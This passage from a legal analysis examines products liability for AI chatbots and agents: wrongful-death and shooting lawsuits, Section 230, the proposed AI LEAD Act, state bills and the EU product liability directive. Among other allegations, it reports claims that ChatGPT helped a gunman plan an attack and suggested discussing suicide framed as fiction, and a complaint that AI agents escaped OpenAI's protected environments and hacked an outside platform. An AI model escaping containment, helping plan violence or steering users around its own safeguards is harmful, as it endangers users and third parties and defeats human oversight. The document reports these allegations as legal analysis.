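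At trial she would have had to prove this. Conway noted that, under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read the product's warning label cannot show that a failure to warn caused the injury. A plaintiff who already knew the risk cannot show this either. Defense lawyers would therefore ask a parent whether she usually reads terms of service. Many courts make an exception when the complaint is that a warning was too hard to notice, since otherwise a company could protect itself by hiding the warning. The rule about known risks will probably matter more over time, because each widely reported chatbot suicide makes it harder for later families to say they did not know the risk.

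The timing of a warning also matters. Lines says that warnings about emotional dependence would have led him to use ChatGPT less and his family to watch him more closely. A warning on his first day might have had that effect, but one that appeared after he thought he was talking to God probably would not have. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. That limitation is specific enough to put in a warning, but Lines must show that OpenAI knew about it, or had reason to know, before his overdose in spring 2025.

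### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court recognized an exception in negligence cases when the defendant caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse. Plaintiffs who allege delusions or dependency are trying to fit this exception. They usually have the chat logs, which record the person's state of mind in far more detail than the evidence in most suicide cases. The logs can also help the company by showing earlier illness or crisis messages that the user ignored. OpenAI could then argue that the user would have attempted suicide anyway, just as General Motors argued that Terri Soule's ankles would have been injured without the alleged defect.

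In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that they had no physical control over him. Conway found a duty anyway, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control that risk. If suicide is one of the risks that a company should have guarded against, it is harder to treat as an unrelated event that breaks the chain of causation.

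California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that the user caused it.

### Crimes by users

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, is suing OpenAI and the accused gunman in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the accused gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims and which gun and ammunition to use, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

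Besides denying that it could have known the gunman's plans, OpenAI argued in its September 2026 motion to dismiss that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. Foreseeability largely decides whether a crime counts as an intervening cause. A crime usually breaks the chain of causation, but not if it is the very risk the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a company that sells defective locks cannot argue that burglary was unforeseeable. Joshi can make a similar argument about a chatbot whose developer trains it to refuse help with violence. But questions about guns or busy times on campus often have innocent explanations, so she probably has to show that ChatGPT should have connected them. She has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In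 Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had already banned her ChatGPT account, and she had opened another, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Victims and their families accuse the company of negligence for not telling the police. Their suits make up a large part of the more than 50 consumer-harm cases that Harrison Dupré counted in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge suits, so the American court may never reach the question of causation.

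Two other suits concern a man who killed his mother and himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case proceed alongside the mother's case in state court, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The mother is like a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. The son's estate has the harder task because he is more like the car's driver, and it must explain why the law should compensate him.

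### Misuse

Misuse defeats a products claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI raised misuse as a defense against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building."

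A use can be foreseeable even if it breaks the terms of use. Teenagers predictably ignore age rules, and developers test whether people can get around safeguards by pretending to write fiction. The misuse defense is stronger when a user has worked hard to defeat a safeguard, particularly by retraining a downloaded model.

Even foreseeable misuse can reduce what a plaintiff recovers, because juries in most states assign each party a percentage of the fault. Since 2023, Florida has generally denied any compensation to a person who was more than 50 percent at fault for his own harm. This rule could defeat many suits over an adult's suicide.

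### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Joshi argues that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT because the chatbot generates its own replies instead of displaying other people's posts, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University Shooting*.

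She is probably right, because the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and OpenAI's system composes ChatGPT's sentences. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, but that argument fits a search tool quoting a web page better than a chatbot. Character.AI is a closer case because its users can write a character's name and description, though Garcia alleged that the replies still came mainly from the company's programming and training data. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output.

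A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned what Snap had built rather than anything a user had posted.

### Attacks on a large scale

If someone used a model to carry out a mass attack, the closest precedents would be suits over fertilizer bombs. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, plaintiffs argued that manufacturers could have sold fertilizer that was harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected these claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) and *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), partly because the bombers' crimes broke the chain of causation.

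An AI developer would have more trouble with this defense. Leading developers test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and publish some of the results, so they can hardly call such crimes unforeseeable. Many developers also run their models on their own computers, where they can watch for attacks and refuse to help with them.

The plaintiff would still have to show that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. That could be hard if the attacker used several models along with ordinary textbooks. Many victims of a cyberattack would have only financial losses, which products liability law usually leaves to contract law. A large enough attack would cost more than the developer could pay, so the threat of lawsuits gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst harms.

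Some attacks may have no human attacker. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. If nobody directed the agents, OpenAI could not blame a criminal. But products liability covers sellers, and an agent that escapes during internal testing may not yet count as sold. The case will not settle that question, because the plaintiffs seek a court order under California's unfair competition law.

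### Two jury verdicts

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million in March 2026, half of it as punitive damages. Meta owed 70 percent and YouTube the rest. The jurors found that both companies had negligently designed their platforms and had failed to warn of the dangers. Both companies dispute the verdict, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on it.

The verdict helps chatbot plaintiffs mainly on causation. Meta's lawyers blamed the woman's troubles on her family life, but the jurors still found that the platforms were a substantial factor. The verdict does not help plaintiffs show that an app is a product, because the judge had dismissed the claims that depended on this before trial. The case also did not involve an AI chatbot or a suicide.

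*Benavides v. Tesla* was a products liability case about a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his dropped phone, ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, so Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, or about $243 million in total. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled.

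In the Tesla Autopilot case, the driver had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he was not watching the road. His misuse reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not end the case, and a plaintiff suing a chatbot company can cite this if the company blames the user. But Autopilot was part of a car, so the court did not have to decide whether software alone is a product. It also did not have to decide whether the software's output was speech, because steering a car is not speech.

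## Statutes that would treat AI as a product

Courts are deciding case by case whether AI is a product, but a legislature could settle the question with a definition. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would do this nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. The European Union has already rewritten its product liability law, and the new rules cover products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

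### What the AI LEAD Act counts as a product

The bill makes every "artificial intelligence system" a product, and defines the term as any software or tool that can make or assist with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, using machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods." The last phrase extends the definition far beyond chatbots. Facebook's news feed, a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, and the formula that scored New Jersey defendants in *Rodgers* would all seem to qualify. The Third Circuit refused to call that formula a product partly because nobody distributed it commercially, but the bill also covers systems that people give away or build for their own use.

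The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, training, testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. A company therefore could not argue that a model's flattery is outside the design just because nobody wrote it on purpose. This would help plaintiffs by treating more of a model's behavior as design rather than content, but the bill does not say whether a jury may hold a company liable for the ideas in an answer.

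### Four grounds for holding a developer liable

A plaintiff has to prove one of four things, and that it caused the harm:

1. The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The developer made a specific promise about the system (an express warranty), and the system did not live up to it.
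4. The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The first two are negligence. The fourth is strict liability in nearly the words of section 402A.

For negligent design, the plaintiff must prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, as under the Third Restatement, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable." But the bill attaches this requirement only to claims "described in subsection (a)(1)," the negligence ground, so a plaintiff who pleads strict liability could argue that she doesn't have to prove an alternative design. Developers would answer that the same sentence includes "unreasonably dangerous," a phrase from the strict liability ground, so Congress must have meant the requirement to cover both grounds. Judges would probably look to state decisions on section 402A, which disagree about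 whether strict liability requires proof of an alternative design.

Two provisions make design claims easier to prove. A system that violates a safety statute or regulation is automatically defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, while compliance is only evidence that the system is safe. A jury may also infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents "ordinarily" result from one. Lanphear (2025), a products liability lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, calls the first provision biased and doubts that anyone knows what "ordinarily" happens with a large model. Both provisions closely follow the Third Restatement, so they are less radical than she suggests. Her doubt about the second is still reasonable, because jurors have no baseline for chatbots like their knowledge that sound bottles do not explode.

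In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A developer need not warn of an obvious risk, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. If the bill had applied in *Garcia*, the company would have had to show that the danger was obvious to a 14-year-old.

The bill covers many more kinds of harm than the common law does, including financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that would be "highly offensive to a reasonable ..." Someone who lost only money because of a defective AI agent could sue the developer even without a contract between them.

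### Deployers, waivers and deadlines

Under the bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including an ordinary person at home. The bill treats a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it and causes harm. Using the system as the developer intended counts as neither substantial modification nor intentional misuse.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may also have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It can then try to recover the money from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. A small clinic that runs a free model from a foreign laboratory could have to pay for a defect it did not help create. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss from the case a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system.

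The bill would bar developers and deployers from using their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out "any forum or procedure," or unreasonably limit their liability. The same ban would cover contracts between developers and deployers. It seems aimed at clauses that require private arbitration or forbid class actions, but the bill does not mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court usually enforces arbitration clauses unless Congress has clearly overridden them.

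The U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. Businesses are missing from this list, even though the headings of the main sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer." A hospital that lost money in an AI-driven hack would apparently have to rely on state law.

Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Time would not count while a person is under 18 or lacks the capacity to make legal decisions because of mental illness, so someone injured at 14 could sue until the age of 22. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there. The Attorney General could ask a court to block those that did not.

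The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, describes the AI LEAD Act as retroactive and sees a possible due process problem. The firm is right that the bill is retroactive, because Section 501 covers any suit under the Act filed on or after enactment, "without regard to" whether the harm came earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, gives the same reading. The due process objection is weaker, because courts usually let Congress impose civil liability for past conduct if it says so clearly and has a rational reason.

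### What the bill would add to state law

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. Its main effect would be to settle whether AI is a product, at least for claims under the Act. Plaintiffs could also recover attorney fees and compensation for kinds of harm that many states exclude.

Under the bill, jurors would still decide most of what they decide now, including whether the developer was careful, whether a safer design was feasible, and whether the system caused the harm. If a plaintiff argued that a chatbot should have been designed to stop role-play with suicidal users, jurors would still need to know how often that design would also interrupt novelists. The bill does not mention Section 230 or specify how much a user's own fault reduces an award. California plaintiffs would probably add a state claim to the federal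 one, because California law makes the manufacturer justify its design.

### Objections to the bill

One objection is cost. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Nicastro argues that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools while foreign competitors caught up. Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* warns that startups would hesitate to enter the market and open-source communities would retreat. It criticizes a broader bill with similar liability provisions, but the argument applies equally to this one.

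In their one-page summary, also from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors answer that the bill does not prescribe development steps and leaves companies free to innovate, and they can cite an endorsement from an AI company, Bria AI. This is a fair answer to complaints about red tape, but it does little for someone who publishes a model's weights for free. The bill has no exemption for small developers or free models. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification," but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Anyone who publishes weights can anticipate that somebody will remove the safeguards. Developers could argue that forbidding this in the license is enough, but the bill does not clearly say so.

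Lanphear's main complaint is vagueness. She asks what "distortion of a person's behavior" means and how anyone would prove it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI says that the bill extends the standards that already apply to cars and toys. That is largely true for deaths and physical injuries, but not for distorted behavior, which has no obvious counterpart in cases about cars. The words "highly offensive to a reasonable person" appear in privacy law, where judges have had decades to work out their meaning.

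The free-speech objection is harder to answer. Nicastro notes that the constitutional protection of AI output is unsettled. The bill declares that it works "without implicating expressive speech," but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by statute. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out an award for emotional distress against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral, partly because "outrageous" was too subjective a standard for speech on public issues. The "highly offensive" standard has the same weakness if the chatbot was discussing religion or politics. Hawley replies that parents can sue when a defective toy car injures a child, so AI should be no different. The comparison works for a missing age check, but not for claims about what a chatbot says, because a toy car produces no speech.

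### Where the bill stands

In August 2026, PolicyRisk's legislation tracker (*AI LEAD Act*) still listed the bill as introduced, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, but Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead a new version with Hawley.

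On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing about AI agents that hack computer systems. He said that agents are "a product" and that the people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The hearing has no formal bearing on the AI LEAD Act because a Homeland Security subcommittee held it and the bill is with the Judiciary Committee.

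Hawley used the hearing to promote a separate proposal with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal computer-crime law. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This negligence standard does not depend on whether the agent is a product. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed that Congress go further and impose strict liability for deaths and serious injuries from AI-related cyber incidents, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

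Another draft, from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither appears to have passed.

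Whether a federal law overriding state AI laws would block products liability claims depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state boating laws and regulations did not stop a man from suing over his wife's death by an unguarded propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices blocked injury claims. A bill that overrides state laws about AI would probably not block ordinary products liability claims unless it used a broad word like "requirements." A state statute written specifically for chatbots would be much more likely to be overridden.

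### New Jersey and other states

A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and impose strict liability. It is far narrower than the AI LEAD Act. It would not cover the scoring formula that New Jersey's courts used in *Rodgers*, because the formula is not a chatbot.

"Strict liability" under the chatbot bill may change less than the term suggests. New Jersey's Product Liability Act of 1987 requires a plaintiff to prove that a product was not "reasonably fit, suitable or safe" for its intended purpose. The manufacturer generally has a defense to a design claim if no practical and feasible alternative existed. If judges read the bill together with that statute, plaintiffs would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove a defect.

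A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make the developer of an AI model strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful for a person to do. A court would compare the model's conduct with a person's instead of looking for a safer design.

California has enacted two laws on harm from AI, but neither makes AI a product. Section 1714.46 only removes the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff suing under this law does not need to show that the chatbot is a product. If the operator had no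 protocol, the plaintiff also does not need to show that one would have been worth its cost, because the law already requires it.

### The European Union's new directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces a products liability directive from 1985. Its definition of a product expressly includes software. Its preamble says this covers AI systems whether people install them or use them over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service.

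Information is still not a product, so Europe also distinguishes design from content. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a newspaper published advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of the intended two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that bad advice does not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because the software that generated it is now a product.

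A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that controls updates remains responsible for defects those updates introduce. It can generally defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defense.

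The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps in two ways. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. American plaintiffs already get this through discovery, so the change matters most in countries such as Germany, where parties have had little power to demand each other's documents. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

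- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Even without these, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. This presumption could decide the case for a family that has chat logs but no access to the model. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

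The directive compensates fewer kinds of harm than the AI LEAD Act. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data that they did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial or reputational harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue an importer or another company inside it.

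The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers. A business that builds exempt software into its own product is responsible for the software's defects.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government proposed a replacement for its statute in 2025. Delay would hurt claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring an older AI system under the new ones.

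The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new products directive doesn't help someone who loses a job to a biased hiring system, so that person still has to rely on other laws.

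| | Is AI a product? | Standard of defect | Who pays | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US common law | Unsettled; some courts say yes for claims about an app's design | Consumer expectations or risk-utility, depending on the state | Makers and commercial sellers, including makers of defective components | Plaintiff proves defect and causation; California makes the manufacturer justify a design that caused injury |
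| AI LEAD Act | Yes, including most software that predicts or recommends | Safer alternative for careless design; "unreasonably dangerous" for strict liability | Developers, and some deployers | Plaintiff proves defect and causation; jury may infer a defect from the incident |
| New Jersey bill | Yes, for chatbots | Probably the state's "reasonably fit, suitable or safe" test | Probably manufacturers and sellers | Plaintiff would probably prove defect and causation |
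| EU directive | Yes, except noncommercial open-source software | Less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires | Manufacturer, or often an importer if it is abroad | Claimant proves defect and causation, but courts presume them in some cases |
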